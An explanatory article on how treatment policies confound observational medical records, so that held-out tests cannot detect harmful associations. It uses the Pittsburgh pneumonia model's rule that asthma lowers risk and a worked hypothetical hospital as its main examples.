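# Confounding in Observational Training Data and Why Held-Out Tests Miss Harmful Associations

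## What observational records contain and what a held-out test measures

Confounding in observational training data is a problem when developers train a predictive model on records of past decisions and others use it to guide new ones. Those decisions gave people different treatment depending on how ill, risky or needy they looked, and the treatment changed what happened to them. A model can learn that a dangerous condition goes with good outcomes because people with that condition got better care. Developers usually check a model by scoring it on records kept out of training. Those records contain the same pattern, so a model can pass the check and still cause harm once people act on its predictions.

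Most of the well-studied examples come from medicine, which has many prediction models. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Similar models inform decisions outside medicine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, a student will drop out or a borrower will repay.

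### Learning a risk and testing it

Nearly all of these models come from supervised learning. A developer collects examples that each pair facts about a person with a label for what happened to them. In a hospital, the facts (called variables or predictors) might be age, blood pressure and existing illnesses, and the label might be death within thirty days. X stands for the facts and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for death and Y = 0 for survival. A training procedure searches a family of formulas for one that matches the recorded outcomes with the least average error. The result is a fitted risk, an estimate of how often Y = 1 among people with a given X. If 200 of the 1,000 patients in the records who were over 80 with low blood pressure died, a well-fitted model will estimate the next such patient's risk at about 20%.

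A flexible formula can also fit coincidences in the data, such as three patients who died and happened to share a birthday. This is called overfitting. A model's score on its own training cases doesn't reveal it, so standard practice is to set aside a separate holdout set, as *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains. The split is usually random. For *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia*, researchers trained a model on a random 75% of the people in each database and tested it on the other 25%. Each person appeared only once, so nobody was in both portions.

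Two measures usually summarise the test. The first is discrimination, measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Suppose two of five test patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and the three survivors had predicted risks of 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The model ranks five correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

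A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the frequencies that occur. For example, about a fifth of the patients with a predicted 20% risk of death should die. A model needs calibration as well as discrimination. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. If every predicted probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, although no woman would have a predicted risk above 1%. A calibration plot would show that these risks were far too low.

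A held-out test is good at catching overfitting. Collins and colleagues used data on 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 trial, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built a model with four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten variables unrelated to death, then refitted it hundreds of times on samples of different sizes. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. On small samples, the AUC in the training cases ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was too high on average. When they held out 30% of each sample, the AUC in the held-out cases was much lower. With very large samples, the difference almost disappeared.

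Collins and colleagues advise against a single random split because it wastes data when the dataset is small and adds little when it is large. They prefer methods that refit the model on many resampled versions of the whole dataset. These methods are statistically better, but they still estimate performance in the population that the records represent.

### What the test assumes

The theory behind the held-out test assumes that every example, past or future, is an independent draw from the same distribution of X and Y, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states. Under that assumption, the held-out cases are a fair sample of future cases, and the model's average error on them is a fair estimate of its future error.

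The "same distribution" assumption covers the treatment policy as well as patients' ages and illnesses, because Y also depends on what doctors did. A treatment policy is the rule or habit by which people with given characteristics receive a given treatment. It may be a written protocol, or just the way one emergency department tends to handle breathless patients. Liu and colleagues restate the familiar task "predict heart disease" as predicting heart disease given one set of hospital protocols for tests and medication, and one mix of patients.

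A random split guarantees that the policy is the same in the training and test data. Developers often describe the two portions as independent, but Collins and colleagues object to the word because both come from the same source. The guarantee doesn't extend to data collected after the policy changes. If surgical technique improves, more patients survive, and a model that was well calibrated on older records will overestimate their risk. Liu and colleagues report the same problem in the courts, where new pretrial services and bail reforms can lower rearrest rates, so a model trained on earlier years will overestimate risk. They cite an argument by Koepke and Robinson, who call the results "zombie predictions".

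Testing the model at another hospital or in a later year, which researchers call external validation, can reveal this dependence, but only to the extent that the patients receive different treatment.

### Two questions for the same records

Observational records come from ordinary practice, in which clinicians, judges or caseworkers chose the treatments instead of assigning them at random. The treatment a person received therefore carries information about that person, which a model can learn. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories*, a 2026 review of clinical prediction, warns that models trained on care logs can conflate disease biology with clinician behaviour.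 Randomisation would break the link between patient and treatment, but it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to get cleaner training data, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) points out.

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what the records leave out. Let D be the treatment a patient received, with D = 0 for ordinary care and D = 1 for intensive care. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(0), what would happen under ordinary care, and Y(1), what would happen under intensive care. Only one of them occurs. For a patient who went to intensive care and lived, the records show Y(1) = 0, where 0 means survival. They don't show Y(0), and no further data about that patient's stay can reveal it.

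So there are two different questions to put to a set of records:

- **Who died, given the care they got?** The answer is the observed risk, P(Y = 1 | X): how often the outcome occurred under the treatment policy in force at the time.
- **Who would die if given ordinary care?** The answer is the risk under ordinary care, P(Y(0) = 1 | X): how often the outcome would occur if everyone with those characteristics received ordinary care.

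The two risks are the same if nobody with those characteristics got intensive care, or if intensive care made no difference to them. Otherwise they can differ. A prediction can therefore be right for an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care but wrong for deciding whom to admit, because admission changes the care.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, find this gap in a model already in wide use. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British general practitioners use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the follow-up period. A person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later went on statins, which is a poor reason for withholding them. What the patient wants to know, in the wording of *A flexible approach to sequential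 prediction under intervention* (2026), is "what is my risk if I take statins" as against "what is my risk if I make no changes". An answer to either is a prediction under intervention, an estimate of the outcome if a stated treatment were given or withheld. Recent work on implementation builds the distinction into its notation: *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) treats a model's predicted probability as a fixed output and does not assume that it equals the risk once use of the model changes treatment.

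A held-out test compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the care people actually received. A model can do better on this test and still estimate a treatment's effect less accurately. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, simulated a treatment that saved lives among very sick patients and did little for healthier ones. A random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees, predicted the outcomes better than a linear model but gave a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. Few of the very sick patients had gone untreated, so the forest had little data for comparing treatment with no treatment in that group, and its errors on those few untreated patients barely changed its overall score.

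Van Calster and colleagues give a similar warning for a different reason. They argue that good discrimination and calibration do not prove that a model can aid decisions about surgery, because neither measure accounts for the harms of wrong decisions. This problem is separate from the missing potential outcome, and both can affect the same model.

### Three situations that share a name

Confounding is a mixing of effects in which an association reflects something other than the effect of interest. In the textbook form, two things share a cause. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of people who carry cigarette lighters, who have more strokes because smoking leads to both carrying a lighter and having a stroke. Writers on machine learning use the word more loosely, to cover three quite different situations.

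A risk factor can prompt treatment that lowers the risk, perhaps so much that people with the factor do better than people without it. The best-known example is a rule, learned from hospital records, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Chen and colleagues call the hospital's treatment policy a "confounding factor" in that case. The label is loose, since the treatment is a consequence of the asthma and the association doesn't require a shared cause. The association accurately describes past practice, but it is a bad reason to withhold care because, as van Geloven and colleagues put it, a patient may be at low risk "exactly because" such patients received adequate treatment.

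Confounding by indication can make a treatment look harmful because clinicians give it to people who already seem to need it, and those people do worse than average. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with the PREDICT equations, which researchers fitted to the records of more than 400,000 primary-care patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the equations predict an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led both to the prescription and to later disease. The lower prediction is therefore no reason to tell her to stop taking the medication. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that fitting the model only to people off medication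 would not help, because untreated people are still a healthier group and the prediction would remain about 8%.

Drug-safety researchers often encounter this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of a hypothetical treatment to see when poor adjustment for severity would make the treatment look useless or harmful.

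Adjustment is hard because the records often omit causes of both treatment and outcome, which are called unmeasured confounders. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists the usual gaps in routine health data: lifestyle, disease severity, whether patients take their medicines, what they buy over the counter, and their social and economic position. Some of the missing information was never written down. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, notes that the choice of treatment depends on a clinician's prognosis for the individual patient. Liu and colleagues suggest that the equivalent in court may be a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanour.

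Both problems can appear in one hospital's records. If the hospital sends its sickest patients to intensive care, and intensive care helps them, intensive care may look dangerous in the records while the illnesses that lead to it look mild.

The remaining situation is selection into the records, where the distortion comes from who is included. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a model of covid-19 infection built from phone app data. Suppose that people who exercise little are more likely to use the app, and so are people with symptoms or a recent contact. Active users will then include an unusually large share who joined because they felt ill. Among users, exercise will be associated with a higher risk of infection even if there is no such link in the population, so a model fitted to their data would be a poor basis for advice about exercise.

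Volunteering has similar effects on a larger scale. UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 people, enrolled only 5.5% of those it invited, and its participants smoke less and die at lower rates than the British population. Access to care also affects who appears in the records. Chen and colleagues report that in the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary-care provider with electronic records.

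Some datasets include only patients who received the treatment. ECMO is a form of life support in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that modelled outcomes after ECMO, all of which included only patients who had received it. The stated main aim of 11 of these studies was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO. But their data included no patients who went without it, so a test set split at random from that data would include none either.

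## The pneumonia case: asthma recorded as a sign of low risk

The asthma rule came from records with the same gap as the ECMO studies. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home, but every patient in their main dataset had been hospitalized.

Their project, Cost-Effective Health Care, was partly about the cost of hospital care. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, which cost over $3 billion. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to find as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, where people with mild pneumonia would usually also be more comfortable. Doctors unsure about admitting someone could consult the model,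 which would ideally be simple enough to work through on paper.

### Eight models with similar scores

The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and covered stays that ended between July 1987 and December 1988. The company MediQual had collected them, mainly to calculate hospitals' death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. The researchers selected 14,199 adults with pneumonia, leaving out people with HIV and anyone hospitalized in the previous week. Clinical experts then chose 46 variables with a known or suspected link to death, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. None of the 46 was a treatment. The values were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, although a doctor would use the model before admission. The outcome was death in hospital within 60 days, which occurred in about 11% of patients. A patient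 who went home alive counted as a survivor whatever happened next.

Cooper and colleagues trained eight models on a random 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. Another was a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, and a third looked up the 400 most similar past patients. The main test, which suited the purpose, measured how many of the patients a model ranked as most likely to survive had died. Fewer than 1.5% of the patients each model ranked in the safest 30% died. For any share between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues also calculated that a future study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to show a real difference between logistic regression and one of the other models.

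Cooper and colleagues knew that predicting deaths and predicting the effects of treatment were separate problems. Two of their eight methods came from research on discovering causes from data, but the team used both only to predict. They noted that several causal graphs can fit the same data, and that the choice between them doesn't affect predictions of death but could affect predictions of what a treatment would do.

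### What 99% survival meant

One of the eight models was a set of rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it worked. A first program searched the training data for rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk", and a second program chose a subset of them. When the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, the model added up the strength of the rules on each side and used the prediction with the larger total. If no rule applied, or the totals tied, it predicted high risk.

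Ordinary accuracy is a poor target for such a program. Since about 90% of the patients survived, calling everyone low risk would be right about 90% of the time and would help nobody. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore gave the two kinds of error different costs. Calling a patient low risk who then died cost *r* times as much as calling a patient high risk who then lived. The program looked for the rules with the lowest average cost on the training data:

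average cost = (*r* × deaths called low risk + survivors called high risk) / all patients

As *r* went up, the program called fewer patients low risk and made fewer fatal mistakes among them. These are some of the results on the 4,352 test patients:

| Cost ratio *r* | Called low risk | Deaths among them | Share who survived | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 90.2% | 89.9% |
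| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 97.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 99.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 | 1 | 99.7% | 16.9% |

The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so a ratio of 30 looked about right. At that ratio, 35% of the patients were in the low-risk group, and 99% of those patients survived.

But they survived in hospital, so the 99% is an observed risk under hospital care, while the question was about care at home. In Ambrosino and colleagues' cost table, the correct answer for each patient is either "outpatient" or "admit". The records don't contain that answer, so the program used survival instead. If a patient would have died at home but the hospital saved them, "low risk" counts as a correct prediction and carries no penalty. A higher cost ratio doesn't help, because it multiplies the penalty only for deaths that happened and leaves out those that treatment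 prevented.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,521 low-risk patients had a condition that kills 1% of people in hospital and 15% of people at home. Sending all 1,521 home would cause about 14 extra deaths, raising the total from 15 to 29, even if home was as safe as hospital for everyone else. The test result would be 99% whether the condition was this dangerous at home or harmless there.

The researchers were open about this. Ambrosino and colleagues called their two groups "low risk" and "high risk" rather than "outpatient" and "admit" because the model had learned to predict deaths among inpatients. They wrote that using it to choose patients for home care meant assuming that people with a very low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues made nearly the same assumption in 1997, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also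 have a very low chance of dying if treated at home.

The assumption is reasonable for a 22-year-old who is at low risk because they are healthy and have a mild infection, but it fails for a patient who is at low risk because the hospital treats them intensively. Both patients can have the same predicted risk.

### The missing outcomes at home

According to Cooper and colleagues, the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital. They thought this would be unethical because some severely ill patients whom clinicians would have admitted would be sent home, where they would do worse.

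They suggested instead randomising which clinicians saw the model's predictions when deciding where to treat a patient. If patients of the clinicians who saw the predictions did at least as well, counting both deaths and serious illness, and more of them went home, the trial would support using the model. Clinicians could still overrule a bad recommendation. The trial would also test what happens when people use the model, which a test on held-out patients could not do.

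As a less ambitious step, the group got records from another pneumonia study that included people treated at home. The study had enrolled 2,287 patients at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. In 1997 the group planned to use these records to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital care.

In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trained 11 models to predict a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The place of treatment was not an input. The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.863. At the threshold they studied, it classed 394 of the 686 test patients as suitable for home treatment, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had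 sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the model could save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments.

The estimated saving depends on the earlier assumption that patients treated in hospital would have had the same outcomes at home. Of the 394 patients recommended for home, 132 had been in hospital. As Cooper and colleagues say, nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. The published counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes were among the hospital patients and two were among the 262 patients at home. The numbers are tiny, but they give no reason to think that the hospital patients were at lower risk.

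Cooper and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the threshold was low, so the model recommended home care only for people at very low risk, and that the model took many patient characteristics into account. The first argument doesn't resolve the original problem, because hospital care may have made the risk low. The second would be stronger if the model had compared similar patients at home and in hospital, but each prediction blended the two.

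### The rule and the decision about the neural network

The project became famous because its rule learner learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the rule appeared one night and the team asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real.

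In 2015, Caruana and colleagues stated as fact that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk fell below average. In 2017, Caruana explained the low risk more tentatively. These patients were "probably" admitted at once and "possibly" sent to intensive care, and they probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner.

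The rule is hard to find in the project's own publications. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma as a variable but don't report a rule about it. Cooper and colleagues don't report one in 1997 or 2005 either. The final rules and the logistic regression in the 2005 study don't use asthma. That study would also have been less likely to find the pattern, because it counted respiratory failure as a bad outcome even if the patient recovered in intensive care.

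So the story relies on an account that Caruana, a member of the team, wrote roughly twenty years later. The pattern itself is not in doubt, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 when they fitted an additive model to data from the same 14,199 patients. But none of these papers reports how many patients had asthma or how many of the patients with asthma died.

The rule mainly affected how the researchers viewed their neural networks, which were the most accurate models and which they had considered testing in a clinical trial. Once the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the researchers assumed the networks had learned it too, and thought they could fix that. They worried about what else the networks had learned, because nobody could read the weights and find out. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive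 treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend against admitting them.

The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the mistake was visible as a single negative weight, which someone could change.

Choosing logistic regression over the neural network gave up some accuracy. Caruana and colleagues report AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a difference of about 0.02 on the other. The larger gap probably exaggerates the network's advantage. In the 2005 study, logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601. More data should not normally make a model worse, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of choosing variables caused the drop.

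The researchers considered several repairs to the networks, and each has a weakness:

- **Retraining without the asthma patients.** The network would have no examples of people with asthma, although doctors would still need predictions for them.
- **Removing the asthma variable.** Other variables, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information. Caruana wrote in 2017 that deleting such variables does not solve the problem.
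- **Recording every asthma patient as a death.** This would keep them out of the low-risk group, but Caruana and colleagues concede that it mixes up care with death. The predicted risks would no longer mean anything.

Changing the weight in the logistic regression requires someone to choose a new number, and inpatient records don't measure the risk to asthma patients treated at home. All of these repairs also require someone to have noticed the harmful association first.

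### Was it intensive care?

The doctors were reasoning from experience. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so the dataset could not confirm that patients with asthma had gone to intensive care. Hospital admission alone does not explain the pattern, because everyone in the data was an inpatient. Patients with asthma either got earlier or better care than the other inpatients or differed from them in some other way.

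It matters why people with asthma had a low recorded risk. If intensive care saved them, sending them home could kill some of them. If asthma somehow protected them from the infection, the model's prediction would also hold at home.

Doctors may have admitted people with asthma as a precaution when their pneumonia was mild enough to send other patients home. Inpatients with asthma would then be less ill, on average, than other inpatients. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) hints at this pattern in Connecticut, where the median organ failure score was 0.15 for patients with asthma and 0.32 for those with no airway disease. A cautious admission policy could produce that difference, but so could a milder course of the disease. If cautious admissions explain the low risk recorded for asthma in Pittsburgh's data, the model could underestimate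 the danger to someone with asthma and severe pneumonia, because it learned from milder cases.

Age is a weaker explanation for the association. People with asthma are often younger than other pneumonia patients, and a rule based only on asthma doesn't adjust for that. But the 2015 additive model had a separate term for age and still associated asthma with lower risk.

The way the hospitals recorded asthma could also have contributed. In this database, a zero means either that a finding was normal or that nobody mentioned it, so "no asthma" includes patients whose history nobody recorded. If some of them arrived too ill to answer questions and died soon after, their deaths would raise the recorded death rate of the group without asthma. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the data can't show how often it happened.

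Biology may also explain some of the lower risk, because asthma involves an overactive immune response, and parts of that response also fight infection. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* describes experiments on mice that lacked the receptor for interleukin-17, one of the immune signals involved. Infection spread further in these mice and more of them died. But *Influenza in Asthmatics*, a review, describes research in which people with asthma had weaker interferon responses, an early defence against viruses.

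Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) reports on American inpatients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections, 23,386 of them with asthma and 203,603 without. The odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for those with asthma. The researchers excluded current and former smokers, so smoking is unlikely to be the reason. But they adjusted only for age, sex, ethnicity, income and other illnesses, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*. Differences in how ill patients were when they arrived could therefore still explain the result.

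Huang and colleagues' own study is more informative about intensive care because all 2,469 patients were already there, with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, the death rate was still 35% lower with stable asthma, although the uncertainty range was 3% to 56%. Admission to intensive care can't explain this difference, but patients with asthma might have been admitted sooner. A moderately strong unmeasured confounder could also account for the result.

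In the same study, six of the 17 patients having an acute asthma attack (35%) died within 28 days. Seven died in intensive care, where the group's adjusted odds of death were about four times those of people without asthma. With only 17 patients, this estimate is very rough. The Pittsburgh data recorded asthma as yes or no, so a model trained on them would treat a person having an attack like a person whose asthma was under control.

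Asthma has also been linked to lower mortality from Covid-19. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, combined 38 Spanish studies covering 260,351 patients. Among people in hospital, the odds of death were 27% lower for those with asthma. Seven of the studies also covered people outside hospital, where a cautious admission policy can't distort the comparison in the same way. In the first of the seven listed, 8 of 354 people with asthma died (2.3%), compared with 757 of the other 13,825 (5.5%). However, the pooled figures aren't adjusted for age or anything else, and the reduction appeared only in studies of older patients. Shi and colleagues mention inhaled steroids and immune differences as possible reasons. They also suggest, as the Pittsburgh doctors did, that people with asthma received extra care because their doctors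 expected them to do badly.

Some direct evidence shows that hospitals sometimes treat people with asthma differently. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* compares the drugs that American patients with and without asthma received in 2009. Doctors gave steroids by mouth or drip to 61% of those with asthma and 29% of those without. Similar shares of the two groups got antivirals overall, but among the 72 patients aged 10 to 17, 89% of those with asthma got them within two days of falling ill, compared with 38% of the others.

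For pneumonia, the evidence is thinner and less striking. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found that people with asthma were younger than other pneumonia patients but had a similar clinical picture and similar outcomes. That fits their scores on the Pneumonia Severity Index, a standard measure of risk. *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) examined severe infections with the bacterium that often causes pneumonia. It did compare admissions to intensive care and found no significant difference, but it included only 11 patients with asthma, too few to settle the question.

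These results don't rule out the doctors' explanation, because a real danger from asthma and better care for people who have it could cancel out and leave similar outcomes. But the results make it less likely that the Pittsburgh pattern holds for pneumonia in general, and more likely that it depends on the hospitals, the period or the way the records were kept. The inpatient records also don't support the statement by Caruana and colleagues that people with asthma are at "much higher risk" if they stay out of hospital, because the dataset had no patients at home. That statement was a medical judgement and a good reason for caution.

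## Theory: how the sign reverses and why the test set agrees

The published Pittsburgh papers don't include the numbers needed to check the doctors' explanation, but a hypothetical hospital can show what would have to be true for that explanation to hold.

This hospital treats 10,000 people for pneumonia, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under either kind of care, and intensive care helps everyone. All the figures are invented:

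| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Risk of death under ordinary care | 25% | 12% |
| Risk of death under intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Share who get intensive care | 95% | 10% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 47.5 | 36 |
| Deaths in ordinary care | 12.5 | 972 |
| Observed risk | 6.0% | 11.2% |

The death counts are long-run averages, so some are fractions. Within each group, who gets intensive care is unrelated to how ill the patients are. It might depend on which beds are free that night. Care at home counts as ordinary care.

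A model trained on these records, with asthma as its only variable, will learn that people with asthma have about half the risk of everyone else.

### When the sign reverses

Let mₐ be the risk under ordinary care in group a, where a = 1 means asthma and a = 0 means no asthma. Let pₐ be the share of the group that gets intensive care, and dₐ the benefit, meaning the amount by which intensive care lowers the risk. If everyone in the group had ordinary care, the death rate would be mₐ. Intensive care lowers the risk by dₐ for a share pₐ of them, so:

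observed risk in group a = mₐ − pₐdₐ

For people with asthma this gives 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.06, and for the others 0.12 − 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.112. The formula also holds when doctors pick the patients who will benefit most, as long as dₐ is the average benefit among patients who got intensive care.

Subtracting one group's observed risk from the other's gives:

observed difference = (m₁ − m₀) − (p₁d₁ − p₀d₀)

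The extra danger of asthma under ordinary care, m₁ − m₀, is 13 percentage points. The extra protection that people with asthma got from treatment, p₁d₁ − p₀d₀, is 18.2 points. The sign reverses whenever the extra protection exceeds the extra danger, so here asthma looks 5.2 points safer.

This condition is quite demanding. With the other figures unchanged, the sign reverses only if the hospital gives intensive care to more than 69% of its asthma patients. The treatment also has to work very well for them. If it lowered their risk by only 8 points, as it does for the other patients, their observed risk would be 17.4% and asthma would still look dangerous.

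In this hospital, effective treatment can reverse the sign only if the doctors send different shares of the two groups to intensive care. If both groups had the same share p in intensive care, the observed difference would be 13 − 12p points, which is still 1 point even when every patient gets intensive care.

Suppose the hospital trusts the model and sends everyone with asthma home. Their risk of death rises to 25%, so 250 of the 1,000 die instead of 60. The 190 extra deaths are 1,000 × p₁d₁. The gap between the model's 6% and the relevant 25% is also p₁d₁, so the model's error is largest where acting on it does the most harm.

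Some decisions depend more on the benefit of treatment than on the risk without it. Liu and colleagues distinguish between targeting people by their baseline risk, which is common practice, and by how much the intervention would help them. If the hospital has one free intensive care bed, using it for a patient with asthma lowers that patient's risk by 20 points, compared with 8 for anyone else. Patients with asthma should come first by either standard, but the model ranks them last.

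### Scoring the model on held-out patients

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better. If a group's observed risk is r and the model predicts q for everyone in it, the group's expected score is:

r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

No prediction can change r(1 − r), which arises because individual deaths are unpredictable. The other term is zero only when q = r, so the best possible prediction is the observed risk, whatever treatment produced it.

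The fitted model predicts a 6.0% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11.2% for the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score on held-out patients is about 0.0952. Suppose we correct the asthma prediction to 25%, the risk that matters when deciding whom to send home. The Brier score worsens to about 0.0988. Measured calibration also worsens, because the corrected model predicts 250 deaths in a group that had 60.

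The AUC falls from 0.525 for the fitted model to 0.475 for the corrected one. The fitted model is barely better than random, as expected with only one variable, but the corrected model is worse than random. A developer choosing between them on any of these measures would choose the fitted model, and people with asthma would be sent home.

The Brier score increases by 0.1 × (p₁d₁)², where 0.1 is the share of patients with asthma. So the penalty for correctly estimating a group's risk without treatment grows with the square of how much treatment reduced that group's death rate.

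*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in child welfare. American agencies receive over 4.1 million calls a year about child abuse and neglect, and call workers must decide which ones to investigate. To help them, some agencies have developed models trained on what happened after earlier calls. One possible outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months.

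If investigations helped certain families, a model trained on all past calls will underestimate the risk those families would face without an investigation. Coston and colleagues point out that a model that estimates this risk correctly will seem to perform badly, because its predictions won't match the recorded outcomes for the families that investigations helped.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this. With 1,000 asthma patients, chance typically moves the recorded death rate by about 0.75 percentage points either way. With 100,000, it moves the rate by less than 0.1 points, so the estimate is usually closer to 6.0%. Cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing on different splits of the records and averages the results, doesn't solve it either, because the same treatment policy applies in every test set.

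Larger models with more variables can divide patients into smaller groups, such as people over 70 with asthma and a wheeze. Each group has its own m, p and d, and the model learns m − pd for each one. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that flexible methods and big data can make predictions more accurate, but they call the neglect of treatment a structural problem that computing power can't solve.

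Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, similarly use the asthma case to argue that the training objective itself causes the problem. Caruana and colleagues had proposed finding such patterns and repairing them one by one, but Schulam and Saria propose training models to predict outcomes under intervention instead. The formula supports their argument about the objective, because predictions for every group that got effective treatment are wrong for decisions about withholding it, even where the sign looks right. In the invented hospital, the 11.2% for people without asthma is also slightly too low.

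### Two worlds with the same records

One could still hope for a cleverer score that detects the danger. To see why none exists, compare the invented hospital with another one:

- **World A.** Intensive care saves lives, as in the table above.
- **World B.** Intensive care does nothing. People with asthma simply have a 6.0% risk of dying wherever they are treated, and everyone else has an 11.2% risk. Perhaps asthma protects against pneumonia in this world.

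Suppose the records list only asthma and death. In both worlds, 10% of patients have asthma, 6.0% of those patients die, and 11.2% of the others die. Asthma and death therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds. But sending the asthma patients home causes 190 extra deaths in World A and none in World B.

Training and testing a model are both calculations on a list of X and Y values. Any given list is equally likely in World A and World B, so any given test result is too. If a model passes a hospital's approval rule 95% of the time in World B, where using it is harmless, it also passes 95% of the time in World A. This holds for AUC, calibration, the Brier score and any other measure that uses only X, Y and the predictions.

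A doctor would, with good reason, call World B absurd because intensive care obviously has an effect. But that knowledge comes from outside the records, like the knowledge the Pittsburgh doctors contributed when they saw the asthma rule. World B is also only the simplest alternative. Without information about treatment, the 6.0% is compatible with any risk under ordinary care, from 0% to 100%.

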